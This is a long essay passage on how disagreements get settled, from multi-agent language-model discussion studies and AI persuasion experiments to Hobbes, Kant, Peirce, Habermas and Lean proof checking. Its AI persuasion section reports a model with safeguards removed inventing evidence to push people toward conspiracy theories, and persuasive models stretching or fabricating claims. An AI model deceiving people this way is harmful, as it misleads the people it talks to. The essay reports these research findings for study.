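
Part of the explanation is that people who lean one way mostly know arguments for that side, so each hears several new reasons to go further and few to turn back. This can be reasonable. Abigail was right to become more confident that the coin favoured heads when she learned that Benjamin had also seen heads. But if all six members of a group read an argument in the same newspaper, they have one reason and may count it as six. People may also go further because they want to seem at least as committed as those around them, regardless of the arguments.

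Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who worked on several of these experiments, thinks that people are much better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing good ones. In a review of the research, he argues that groups therefore do better the more their members' opinions conflict, because they spend more of their time evaluating, whereas nobody in a like-minded group has a reason to look for flaws. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that members should also have the same incentives. The students in Neuchâtel disagreed about Linda but all wanted to solve the problem, while opposing lawyers in a trial gain nothing by admitting that the other side is right.

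### Language models that argue until they agree

AI researchers have tried to get the same benefit from language models. They give a question to several copies of a model, show each copy the others' answers, and let it revise its own. After a few rounds, they take the most common answer. They usually call this "multi-agent debate", but no judge picks a winner, so "discussion" describes it better.

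In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether discussion adds anything to voting. They had five copies of a small language model answer questions from seven standard tests, covering subjects that included arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72%, a vote among five copies that answered independently got 77%, and the best form of discussion followed by a vote got 74%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%, in the same order.

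A vote helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five voters each have a 60% chance of picking the right one of two answers, the majority will be right about 68% of the time.

Choi and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why discussion might not help any further. Their model of a discussion works like a game with urns. Suppose each of five copies has an urn with six balls marked with the right answer and four marked with a wrong one. Each copy draws a ball at random, gives the answer on it and puts it back. It then hears all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each.

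On average, three of the five answers will be right, so each urn will then contain nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. The share rises to 67% if four answers are right and falls to 53% if only two are. Averaged over all possible discussions, it stays at 60% however many rounds follow. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. The result holds only if the copies whose answers a model receives are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself.

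Discussion can also make the final vote less useful. Copies that have received the same answers have similar urns, so they tend to be wrong on the same questions.

However, the theorem assumes that the copies only count answers. A right answer with a proof adds one ball, as does a wrong answer with no reason. The theorem therefore cannot show that argument is useless, because it describes a conversation in which arguments have no effect. Among Trouche's students, by contrast, those who were right kept their answers and many who were wrong changed theirs, so the average went up.

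Experiments can test whether language models behave more like students or like urns. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of the copies stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but on one test discussion made the results worse. Without discussion, five copies of the Qwen model got 99% of the arithmetic problems right by voting. After three rounds in which each copy saw all the others' answers, the vote was right only 67% of the time. A single copy working alone got 81%, so the urn model does not explain the whole drop.

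Choi and colleagues then made any copy that gave the right answer keep it for the remaining rounds. After five rounds, accuracy in formal logic was 68% instead of 50%. This method imposes the right answer, so it needs somebody who already knows it. When the researchers instead had the copies favour the previous round's majority answer, average accuracy after discussion rose to about 76% for the Qwen model, still slightly below a plain vote.

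Copies of one model gain little from discussion, perhaps because they had the same training and are given the same question. They therefore disagree mostly by chance, and none has information the others lack. Choi and colleagues told the copies to answer as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. On medical questions, discussion then scored 84%, compared with 82% for a vote. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, the vote still scored much higher.

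A more recent study, *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), had three small models mark solutions to problems as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. The models then criticized each other's verdicts until they were unanimous, for up to five rounds. Discussion made the marking less accurate in every arrangement tested, including one with three different models. The procedure was meant to produce agreement, and the models often reached it by giving up correct verdicts.

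Choi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which groups of models tended to settle on the majority's answer even when it was a common misconception. By contrast, five students in Neuchâtel each won over a group that had unanimously disagreed with them. But most of the experiments with models used ones small enough to run on a single computer, and better models may be better at recognizing a good argument from another copy of themselves. Choi and colleagues tried a model about four times larger on two of the tests, and discussion did about as well as voting.

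### A chatbot against conspiracy theories

Language models have been much more successful at changing people's minds. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied a hard case, belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists think that these theories meet psychological needs, such as a need to feel in control, and that believers will therefore resist evidence. Costello et al. suspected instead that nobody had shown believers good enough evidence about their particular theory.

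Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their evidence. Others chatted with it about something unrelated. Arguing with the model reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. It also appeared among people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched.

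According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims in the model's arguments as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, though less strongly. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Science News in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs behind such beliefs remain. He compared conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry. He may be right, but if people believe a theory less while their needs are unchanged, they have presumably responded to the evidence.

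The study also had problems with its data. *Science*, which published it, issued *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the paper and the published analysis had applied the criteria for screening participants inconsistently. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. On the evidence so far, the mistakes concern who should have been counted and do not change the main finding.

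Related experiments had similar results. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to theories with centuries of prejudice behind them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it on theories about events so recent that investigators still knew little. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they recruited 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to the chatbot, some read a sheet of 15 facts, and the rest discussed whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot could still weaken belief in the theories, although it sometimes had to say that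 nobody yet had enough information.

### A chatbot in favour of conspiracy theories

All these chatbots argued for the truth, or at least for what the best evidence supported, so the experiments can't show whether people changed their minds because the arguments were true or because the chatbot argued well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model argue both sides in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

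Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. A language model argued against the theory with some people, and with others it argued for the theory and was free to lie. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions.

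One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence for this, the participant was 99% confident.

People who heard the model argue for a theory also rated its arguments as stronger and reported learning more than people who heard it argue against one. A model that can invent evidence can always produce new claims, and Costello and colleagues suggest that the false claims seemed more informative because they were more surprising.

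Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When participants later wrote a mock social media post, the case against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, and the case for it had little.

The researchers also told people when the model had misled them, and a second conversation then corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this brought belief down to about six points below where it had started. The participant with the theory about aircraft ended at 10%. It is encouraging that the false beliefs were so easy to remove, but the two arguments did not compete on equal terms, because people already knew that the first one had misled them.

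In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. In conversations promoting a theory, the share of plainly false claims fell from 23% to 6%.

People still moved 4.6 points towards the theories, even though most of the theories were false and the model's claims were mostly accurate. A speaker can support a false conclusion with true statements by leaving out the ones that count against it. An instruction to be truthful helps a great deal, but an instruction to tell the whole truth would presumably help more. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote the theories at all.

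### More claims, less accuracy

Political persuasion better shows what happens when persuaders compete and nobody asks them to be accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after each attempt. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made.

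The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Tailoring the argument to information about the listener added less than a point. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

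People responded to reasons more than to flattery or stories, which seems encouraging for argument. But the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that has to produce a lot of facts for one side probably soon uses up the best ones, then stretches the rest or makes some up.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared newer models with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations of about 15 minutes, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people who tried, including ordinary members of the public, was estimated to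 be as persuasive as the AI systems were on average.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. A human debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while an AI system wrote nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers limited a system to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

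Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations with different kinds of persuader. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. With only 13 groups, the gap between those figures is uncertain, but other evidence supports it. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

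So these listeners mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, rather than preferring the false ones, and some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders. But when a false claim persuades as well as a true one and is easier to produce, a persuader who only wants to win has no reason to be accurate.

Most of the effect of a single conversation on people's political views wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. These results are hard to compare with those of the conspiracy experiments, which followed people for only two months.

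### When the persuasive argument is the true one

In Paris, nobody who had the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem gave it up for a bad argument, but in the experiments on conspiracy theories, bad arguments worked about as well as good ones. Some of this difference comes from the choice of participants. The students who resisted had already solved the problem, while Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure. But students who couldn't solve a problem could often recognize the solution, whereas people who were unsure about aircraft trails could not tell that a chemical test had been invented.

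A student who is told that the ball costs 5 cents can check by adding up the prices. Everything needed for the check is on the page, and the addition will expose any false argument. A person who is told that a laboratory found aluminium in the rain has to trust the speaker or look it up, and few people do that in the middle of a conversation. They can judge whether the conclusion would follow from the claim, but this doesn't help if the claim is false. Laughlin and Ellis's third condition, that those who are wrong can recognize the right answer, is then not met.

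True arguments should therefore tend to win in mathematics and logic, if people take the time to follow them, and in other subjects to the extent that listeners can check the facts. Disagreement within the group helps because it gives somebody a reason to check. The chatbot's listeners had nobody else in the conversation who knew the subject and wanted to prove it wrong.

Without such an opponent, accuracy depends on whoever controls the speaker. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the truthfulness of persuasive AI to depend less on its audience than on the companies that train it and the people who deploy it. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction the participants never saw gave truth a clearer advantage than their own judgement did.

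## Hobbes's case for an agreed judge, and the replies to it

Hobbes concluded that people who disagree need a judge whose decision they have promised in advance to accept. He wrote *Leviathan* in Paris during the English civil war, when both king and Parliament had plenty of arguments. He would not have been surprised that discussion left the people of Boulder and Colorado Springs further apart.

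### The argument of *Leviathan*

Hobbes's argument is in chapter 5 of *Leviathan*, in Part I. It starts from his view that all reasoning is a kind of reckoning. Just as a bookkeeper adds up sums, a logician adds two names to make a statement, then adds statements to make a proof.

1. Reckoning done properly never gives a wrong result. Hobbes calls arithmetic "a certain and infallible art."
2. Anyone can reckon wrongly, including professors of arithmetic and the most careful reasoners on any subject.
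3. So a conclusion is not certain because one person has reached it, or because a great many people have.
4. Nature has not provided a right reason that the parties could consult instead.
5. When two people disagree about an account, they must therefore agree to treat some arbitrator's reason as right, or else they will fight or leave the matter undecided.
6. The same is true of every other kind of debate.

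Step 4 is the most important. People who are losing an argument often appeal to reason, but so do their opponents. Hobbes thought that people who demand right reason as a judge only want everyone else to accept their own reasoning. He compares them to a card player who treats whichever suit he has most of as trumps, even after the trump suit has been turned up.

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, Hobbes had gone further and denied that right reason exists at all. Bardin (2018), in *Materialism and Right Reason in Hobbes's Political Treatises*, finds that Hobbes's use of the term changed from one political work to another. The version in *Leviathan* is easier to defend, because if there were no right way to add up an account, nobody could get it wrong. Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that neither party can prove to the other's satisfaction that he is right.

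In the *Elements*, Hobbes lists things for which people need a common measure, including what is right, what is good, what belongs to whom, what a pound is and what a quart is. Socrates told Euthyphro that a scale ends disputes about weight, but Hobbes noticed that somebody first has to define the pound. He treats the other items on his list the same way. If people doubt whether a strangely deformed newborn is human, he wants the law to decide, not Aristotle or the philosophers. A ruler can make something a pound by calling it one, and he can decide how people must treat the child, but it is much harder to believe that his decision makes the child human.

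In Hobbes's argument, a dispute can also remain undecided. Two historians can disagree about the date of a battle for the rest of their lives. The case for a judge is strong only when people have to act on an answer together, as when two people claim the same field.

### Rules for arbitrators

Ten chapters later, in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes turns his conclusion into rules. He calls them laws of nature, meaning roughly what reason recommends to anyone who wants peace. People who disagree about what someone did, or whether it was lawful, should submit to an arbitrator. Nobody may judge his own case, however fit he is, because the other party would have an equal claim to judge it. Hobbes also rules out any judge who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory, and he calls such an interest a bribe even if the judge cannot avoid it. When it is one party's word against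 the other's, the judge should rely on further witnesses.

Hobbes argues that judges should be impartial and listen to witnesses because this helps keep the peace, although such judges will probably also be right more often than biased ones who don't listen. A biased judge, he says, discourages people from using judges and so helps to cause war. For things that people can neither divide nor share, his rule is to draw lots. A lottery ends the dispute without giving anyone a reason to think the winner had the better claim.

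In the *Elements*, Hobbes explains that an arbitrator must decide as he thinks right, without favour or hatred, but does not promise that his decision will be just. If he did, the loser could complain that he had broken his promise. The parties would then be judging the decision themselves, and their dispute would start again.

This is consistent, because by step 2 the arbitrator's reason is as fallible as anyone else's. It also means the argument gives the loser no reason to believe the verdict. Hobbes seems to have been content with this. In Part III of *Leviathan*, he considers a man who says some words over a piece of bread and claims that God has turned it into a god. It still looks like bread, so Hobbes sees no reason to believe him before asking the sovereign, who is also head of the church. If the sovereign confirms the miracle, a subject may not contradict it. But "thought is free",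 so in private he can consider who benefits when people believe in such miracles, and decide for himself whether to believe this one.

Hobbes also wanted rulers to influence beliefs, by slower means. In the *Elements*, he says that force cannot suddenly remove opinions acquired through long education. He therefore wanted universities to teach the true doctrine of law and politics to young men, whose minds he compared to white paper. Such teaching might well produce assent, but it would work about as well for a false doctrine.

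### Why nobody disputes geometry

Geometers seem to agree without a judge. Hobbes had two explanations for this, and they do not fit together very well.

In chapter 5, Hobbes attributes geometers' agreement to their method. They begin with definitions, and he thought that everyone reasons alike, and well, from good principles. In chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*, he attributes it to indifference. People do not care what is true about lines and figures, because it does not interfere with anyone's ambition, profit or lust. Hobbes had no doubt that if the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles had threatened the power of rulers, they would have done their best to suppress it by burning all the books of geometry.

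Hobbes claims only that people would have suppressed the theorem, even if they did not dispute it. Burning a book stops others from learning a proof, but it does not give the person who burned it a reason to think the proof is wrong.

Which explanation is right matters for politics. If geometers agree because of their definitions, good definitions might bring agreement about justice too. Hobbes hoped for something like this in his dedication of the *Elements* to the Earl of Newcastle. He planned to start from principles that people's passions would not lead them to distrust, and to build on them until nobody could overthrow the result. But if geometers agree because they have nothing at stake, careful definitions will not help much, because almost any conclusion about property or power will hurt somebody, who can then attack the definitions.

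Hobbes also has to persuade people to accept a judge without a judge's help, because until they accept his argument, there is no arbitrator to tell them that he is right.

### Hobbes and Wallis

Hobbes was about forty, according to his friend John Aubrey, when he saw a copy of Euclid open at Pythagoras's theorem. He is supposed to have exclaimed, "By God, this is impossible", a remark that Oakeshott (2000) repeats in *Introduction to Leviathan*. Aubrey says Hobbes then read the proof, the earlier proofs it relied on, and so on until he was convinced. If the story is true, an argument compelled Hobbes to believe what he had just rejected, with no arbiter present.

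His later experience was very different. In 1655, when he was 67, Hobbes claimed in *De Corpore* to have squared the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, traditionally with only a straightedge and compass. As Graves (1999) recounts in *Squaring the Circle*, John Wallis, a clergyman and Oxford's professor of geometry, replied the same year with *Elenchus Geometriae Hobbianae*. "Elenchus", meaning refutation, is also the word scholars use for Socrates's method.

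Hobbes gave up that proof but produced others. Wallis refuted a new attempt in the late 1660s, and Hobbes published a reply. In *An Accompt of a small Tract, entituled, THOMÆ HOBBISS Quadratura Circuli* (1669), Wallis says that he immediately wrote a second refutation. They were still quarrelling when Hobbes died in 1679, aged 91. Hobbes thought nobody was stupid enough to persist in a geometrical mistake, but he did so himself for more than twenty years. Oakeshott remarks that Hobbes was often wrong in mathematics and rarely retracted an opinion.

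The trouble arose partly because Hobbes and Wallis disagreed about how to do geometry. Wallis used algebra heavily, but Hobbes did not think algebra could overrule a geometrical construction. They therefore shared less of a procedure than Hobbes's remarks about geometry suggest.

Hobbes and Wallis also had a great deal at stake. Jesseph, in *Geometry, Religion and Politics* (2018), argues that Wallis mainly wanted to destroy Hobbes's reputation as an authority on politics, philosophy and religion. Any mistake Hobbes admitted would have helped Wallis do this. The areas of circles now affected their interests, and Hobbes behaved as chapter 11 of *Leviathan* would lead one to expect. Jesseph concludes that Wallis succeeded in exposing the faults in Hobbes's geometry but failed to discredit his philosophy as a whole.

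The two men neither appointed an arbitrator nor came to blows. Their dispute stayed undecided between them, but other mathematicians could read the proofs and were not persuaded that Hobbes had squared the circle. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can square a circle with straightedge and compasses. An argument can therefore settle a question for nearly everyone who understands it without persuading the person who is wrong.

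An arbiter could have ended Hobbes's quarrel with Wallis over squaring the circle much sooner. Hobbes had tutored the future Charles II in Paris, and on Hobbes's own theory the king could have ruled in his favour and forbidden Wallis to publish, but Hobbes's proof would still have been wrong.

### Who judges the judge?

An arbitrator may be corrupt, or may decide things that nobody asked him to decide. If the parties can appeal to someone else, the same may be true of that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains how Hobbes used this regress to support his own view. If the law limits a ruler's power, somebody has to decide whether he has exceeded the limit. If that person's power is limited too, someone else has to judge him, and so on. Hobbes argued that the chain can end only with an authority that has no limits, so people need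 an absolute ruler.

But Hobbes did not eliminate private judgement altogether. Subjects owe obedience only while the ruler protects them, and they may resist if he threatens their lives. Each subject apparently has to decide whether the protection is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that John Bramhall, a bishop of the time, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell’s Catechism" and that commentators still disagree about how serious this problem is.

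The objection seems serious for Hobbes's claim that the judge's authority must be unlimited, but much less serious for arbitration in general. A judge can make final decisions without unlimited power if nearly everybody usually complies. US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the court was not final because it was infallible, but infallible only because it was final. Its ruling ends the case, but a later court can still decide that the ruling was a mistake. Hobbes himself held that a judge who has made an error should not repeat it in the next similar case.

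Verdicts also need interpreting. Hobbes imagines a law that anyone driven out of his house by force shall get it back by force. A man carelessly leaves his house empty and returns to find somebody keeping him out by force. The law's wording does not include his situation. Hobbes thinks the law obviously covers him, since the lawmaker must have intended to be fair, but the occupant could read it more literally.

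A commentary on the law would only give people another text to argue about. As Achilles found with the Tortoise, somebody eventually has to apply a rule instead of writing down another. Hobbes therefore wanted the sovereign to appoint the interpreters, and he saw that a cunning interpreter could become the real lawmaker. In a small dispute, the parties can ask the arbitrator what she meant. If she orders quiet in the evenings and the two neighbours disagree about when evening starts, she can tell them that it starts at seven.

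### Choosing a judge without one

The parties still have to agree on an arbitrator. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates argued that any choice would be a bad one, partly because nobody wiser than Protagoras was available. Hobbes accepted in the *Elements* that people will never agree about who is wisest, since everyone thinks himself at least as able to govern others as they are to govern him. But he thought the parties needed only someone they both trusted, who had no stake in the result and whose decision they had promised to accept.

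Hobbes's contemporaries proposed a different judge, the trained expert. In *A Dialogue between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws*, published after Hobbes's death, one speaker objects that if laws must agree with reason, anyone can disobey a law by calling it unreasonable. The other replies with the judge Edward Coke's view that law depends on an "artificial" reason, acquired through long study and experience, and that generations of learned men have refined English law beyond what any one person could devise. The first speaker is not satisfied. Coke's view is a good reason to have lawyers judge a dispute about a lease, but people who distrust lawyers will not accept that view when a lawyer presents it.

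People often manage to choose an arbitrator even when they agree about little else. Each side may name one person, and those two then choose a third. Business partners can name an arbitrator in their contract, before either knows what they will quarrel about or who will benefit. These methods fail if one side expects to win a fight or would rather have no decision at all.

### The problem of the criterion

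Sextus Empiricus raised the difficulty in a more general form. He used "criterion" for whatever people use to tell true from false, such as a wise man's judgment, sight or reason. Philosophers disagree about which criterion is correct. They would need an agreed criterion to settle the dispute, but they cannot have one until the dispute is settled. Assuming a criterion, or testing it by a further one, leads to the same problems that Agrippa's modes raise for proofs.

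Sextus doubted that people could settle a disagreement by trusting whoever is cleverest. Someone cleverer may come along later and disagree, and a very clever person can make a false claim look true without less clever people being able to tell. Listeners in the experiments on AI persuasion were in a similar position when they found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally convincing.

Hobbes's arbitrator avoids the problem because the parties only have to accept her, and nobody has to prove that she is a reliable guide to the truth. Sextus lived in a similar way, saying that sceptics follow the laws and customs of their country without holding that these are correct.

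Anyone who also wants the right answer still has to face this problem. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that people can start from particular things they know, such as that they have hands, and work out criteria that fit them. For example, people first trust a scale because it shows that a stone is heavier than a feather, which they already know. Later they trust it over their own hands when two stones feel about equal. Chisholm admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic, but he thought that every other answer does too. His approach is reasonable where people start from the same clear cases. Euthyphro and his relatives don't, because they disagree about the very case they are sure about.

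### Kant's court of criticism

Immanuel Kant answered Hobbes by name in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He agreed that people without a common law live in a state of injustice and violence, and that they must leave it and submit to lawful constraint. He thought philosophers were in the same condition. Some had offered proofs that the world must have had a beginning, and others that it could not have had one. Each side could refute its opponents but not defend itself, so whoever spoke last seemed to win, and the peace that followed was uncertain.

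Kant therefore also wanted a court, but not one with a ruler as its judge. His court was criticism, an examination of what reason is able to know. He would use it to examine whether the two sides were entitled to their shared assumptions, without entering the original dispute.

Kant's treatment of the age of the world is an example. Two people who argue about whether something smells good or bad are both wrong if it has no smell. Kant thought that both sides in the argument about the world made a similar mistake by assuming that the world exists as a complete whole, independently of how people experience it. Without this assumption, he argued, the world as a whole has neither a finite age nor an infinite one.

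This suggests a reply to step 4 of Hobbes's argument. Hobbes argued that right reason has to be somebody's reason, so the parties must agree on whose to accept. Kant replied, in effect, that it need not belong to anyone in particular. He wrote that reason has no dictatorial authority and that its verdict is only the agreement of free citizens, each of whom must be able to state objections and even cast a veto.

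Hobbes could object that reason is now judging its own case, which his rules forbid. Kant would presumably answer that nothing else could judge it, since anyone who criticizes reason has to use it. In practice, people also have to accept the court's findings. Kant claimed to have solved every problem in metaphysics, or at least to have provided the key to solving it, but other philosophers immediately began to dispute his account of space and time, and they still do. If every citizen has a veto, one stubborn person can also delay the verdict forever. Kant describes a fair settlement well, but gives little reason to expect one within any given time.

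### Peirce and the method of authority

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared ways of settling opinion in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877). The simplest is to keep one's existing beliefs and avoid anything that might change them. Peirce thought this fails because people meet others who think differently and cannot help being influenced by them. He concluded that a community has to settle its members' opinions together.

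Peirce called one way of settling opinion the method of authority. An institution teaches the correct doctrines to the young, repeats them constantly and prevents anyone from teaching contrary ones. Where this is not enough, Peirce observed, a massacre of those who disagree has proved very effective. Hobbes did not recommend killing dissenters, but he wanted the sovereign to control the universities and decide which books people could publish.

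Peirce granted that authority has kept large societies together for centuries, and that there may be no better method for most people. But he argued that it fails because no institution can regulate opinions on every subject, and some people will notice that other countries and other ages have believed different things. They will realize that they hold their own beliefs only because of where they were born, and begin to doubt them. The converted subjects of Locke's rulers would begin to have the same doubts as soon as they traveled.

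Peirce proposed instead that beliefs should depend on something that nobody's thinking can affect. His later essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) gives the example of the speed of light. One scientist works it out from the apparent positions of the stars, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another with mirrors in a laboratory. Their first results may differ, but they come closer together as the methods improve. Unlike the agreement that a censor produces, this is good evidence of truth, because such different methods are unlikely to all go wrong in the same way.

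Peirce still relies on an arbiter, because he appeals to facts, one of the four kinds described at the beginning. Unlike a human judge, facts cannot be bribed, but people still have to work out what they imply, and Alice and Bob could not agree on this however many drug reports they read. Peirce's method also has no time limit, and it offers little help with a dispute like Euthyphro's.

Hobbes would have added that scientists need peace. He thought that a country without a common power would have no arts, no letters and no knowledge of the earth. This is a fair point, and it suggests that people may want both a judge to keep order and open inquiry to find the truth. But they cannot have both if the judge also controls inquiry. Hobbes defended censorship by claiming that a doctrine contrary to peace cannot be true. He gave no good reason for this, and his own remark about burning the geometry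 books suggests otherwise, since a theorem that upset a ruler might disturb the peace and still be true.

### Habermas and the better argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas comes closest to thinking that argument can compel agreement by itself. He writes of the "unforced force" of the better argument, which moves people without threatening them. In an essay on discourse ethics (1983), he adopts rules for discussion from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, everyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Habermas argues that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in such a discussion.

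He thinks that anyone who argues seriously already relies on these rules, so people don't have to choose them. As evidence, he points out that it would be odd to say "I finally convinced her by lying." The speaker should say "I talked her into it." It would be just as odd for a group to say that it had convinced itself a rule was fair by silencing everyone who objected.

These examples give Habermas some support, but they prove less than he wants. Many people would say that a swindler convinced his victims. Even if "convince" does imply good reasons, someone who only wants to win doesn't have to claim that he convinces anyone. Thrasymachus and Callicles kept talking after they had stopped arguing in Habermas's sense.

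The usual objection is that his conditions never hold. People run out of time, some speak better than others, and those with power rarely set it aside. Some of the people affected cannot take part at all, like Euthyphro's workman, who was already dead. If valid rules are those everyone would accept under perfect conditions, people who disagree about a rule will probably also disagree about what everyone would accept under those conditions. Each can claim that an ideal discussion would have supported him, just as Hobbes's opponents claimed to have right reason on their side.

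Habermas accepts that real discussions fall short of the ideal and thinks institutions are needed to bring them closer to it. The rules are still useful for criticism. If a committee adopted a policy after excluding the people it would harm, that is a good reason to distrust the committee's agreement, even if an ideal discussion would have reached the same conclusion. Such faults are easier to identify than how the discussion would have ended without them.

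He also changed his mind about truth. In the 1970s, he had explained it as what people would agree on in an ideal discussion. By *Truth and Justification* (1999), he held that even ideal agreement about the physical world could be mistaken, because the facts do not depend on discussion. He kept the older view for morality, where he thought no further facts could make such an agreement wrong. Socrates's question to Euthyphro applies here, since people in an ideal discussion might accept a rule because it was already fair.

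Even Habermas does not expect legislators to argue until they all agree. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he treats a majority vote as a pause in a discussion that can resume. The vote decides what everyone has to do in the meantime, and the minority may keep trying to change the majority's mind.

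## Proofs that anyone can check

As a young man, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz read Hobbes and agreed that all reasoning is reckoning. Hobbes thought that two people who disagree about a sum need a judge, since either may be wrong, but Leibniz was more hopeful and thought they needed a better way of calculating. He wanted to invent a language in which every idea had its own sign, so that mistakes in reasoning would be as easy to spot as mistakes in arithmetic. Philosophers who disagreed would then say to each other, "Let us calculate," and sit down with their pens to settle the question.

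In notes from 1679, Leibniz tried assigning numbers to ideas. If *animal* is 2 and *rational* is 3, then *man*, defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6. Anyone can check the division without trusting him. But someone who believes that a creature is human because of its parents, rather than its ability to reason, will give *man* a different number, and division can't show which number is right. Hobbes had the same difficulty with the deformed newborn.

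Leibniz also hoped for a procedure that would find the answer to any question stated in his language. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can do this even for questions of pure logic. Checking an existing proof is much easier, and in mathematics this smaller part of Leibniz's plan has largely worked.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean. People write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean as code, and a core program called the kernel checks each proof against its statement (*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, 2026).

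Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In the formal statement, they must define an even number as one that equals *a* + *a* for some whole number *a*. Given two even numbers, *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, they then need a whole number that gives the sum of the two when added to itself, and they choose *a* + *b*. To show that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), they swap and regroup the terms, citing a law of arithmetic for each step. The kernel checks that each cited law permits the step.

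People rarely write all these steps themselves, and instead use other programs or AI systems to fill them in. These tools can be unreliable without doing much harm, because everything they produce has to pass the kernel. The kernel is small enough for an expert to read, and programmers have written independent versions of it, so a bug in one would probably show up as a disagreement with another.

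The objection Carroll's Tortoise makes would be hard to raise against Lean's kernel. If a proof contains A and "if A, then Z", Lean obtains Z by applying the second to the first, much as a calculator applies the square root function to a number. The program carries out the rule, so nobody has to add it as a premise. But the Tortoise could still read the result and refuse to believe Z.

Lean allows people to leave gaps by writing "sorry" where a proof should be. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls this a charming feature, because mathematicians can use it to assume a famous conjecture and rigorously check what would follow. A reader can find such gaps with a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) used this command to confirm that its main results rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

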